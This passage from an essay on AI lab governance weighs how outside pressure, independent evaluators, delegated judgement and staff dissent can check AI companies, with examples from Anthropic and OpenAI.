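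Money can also make an evaluator less independent. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, although the two companies already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a lab while doing other significant business with it.

### Pressure from outside

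Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, argues that people should put much more pressure on AI companies. He wants staff to object loudly and sometimes resign, journalists to investigate, and experts to explain what the companies are doing wrong. He thinks this works because many people at the labs want to do the right thing, and the companies are afraid of losing staff who decide that their employer doesn't. Pressure can also work faster than legislation.

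Wiblin's main example is a federal AI bill that Anthropic drafted and privately circulated. Under the draft, the government could stop a company from training a dangerous model only if the commerce secretary convinced a particular federal court that the risk was imminent. Each order would expire after 45 days. States would lose the power to require safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. He understood why Anthropic might not want to give a hostile administration more discretion, but he thought states should keep the power to act.

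After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state law, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. But when Wiblin spoke, Anthropic had not offered to let states themselves halt training. OpenAI backed down more fully in 2024 over its non-disparagement agreements. Both companies might have changed course anyway, and people tend to remember the campaigns that worked.

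Outside critics also gave Anthropic's staff a detailed account of the draft. An employee with no time to read the bill could compare that account with her leaders' and ask her policy team about the differences. This could weaken private deference, although she might start trusting Wiblin instead.

Pressure could also make staff more defensive. Someone who thinks critics are attacking her friends unfairly may keep her doubts to herself, especially if she expects the critics to quote her. Critics who describe a company's actions accurately and give it credit when it improves are less likely to have this effect.

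### Letting someone else judge the employer

Buck Shlegeris suggested that busy employees leave the judgement of their company to someone with a smaller conflict of interest. One critic of Anthropic's governance has suggested a possible version of this. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to appoint a majority of the company's board, could employ a safety researcher who owned no Anthropic shares and whom Anthropic couldn't dismiss. That person would have inside access without depending on the company for a living.

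Employees who relied on such a person would still be deferring. If she is right 80% of the time and everyone follows her, they will all be wrong 20% of the time. If three such people judged independently, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The three would have to work separately, and staff would have to tell outsiders whose judgement they were repeating. Nobody seems to have tested the idea at a lab, and employees might choose a delegate who already shares their opinion of the company.

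### What more dissent could cost

Wider discussion makes leaks more likely. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of a leak that year is about 10% with 20 people and 63% with 200. Some secrets could help a rival or a criminal build dangerous systems. But restricting who sees a test result also makes it more likely that someone who could interpret it never sees it. Labs could reduce this conflict by restricting technical details more tightly than evidence about how models behave.

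Open argument can also give too much influence to people who sound confident. Cameron Anderson and colleagues found in 2012 that overconfident people gained status in groups because others mistook their confidence for competence. A critic who puts the risk of disaster at 90% may therefore win more support than a better-informed colleague who says she doesn't know. People have less reason to exaggerate when they write down estimates that the lab can later compare with what happened.

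Staff pressure can also push a company towards a worse decision, as Shlegeris feared it would at Anthropic. In the most powerful example so far, most of OpenAI's employees threatened in 2023 to leave unless Altman returned. The threat worked, and more business-minded directors replaced most of the old board, as Platformer recounts. People still disagree about whether the board was right to remove him, but its power to do so was meant to check the company's leader, and the staff overrode it. Giving employees more influence mostly strengthens the leader if they have already adopted the leader's beliefs.
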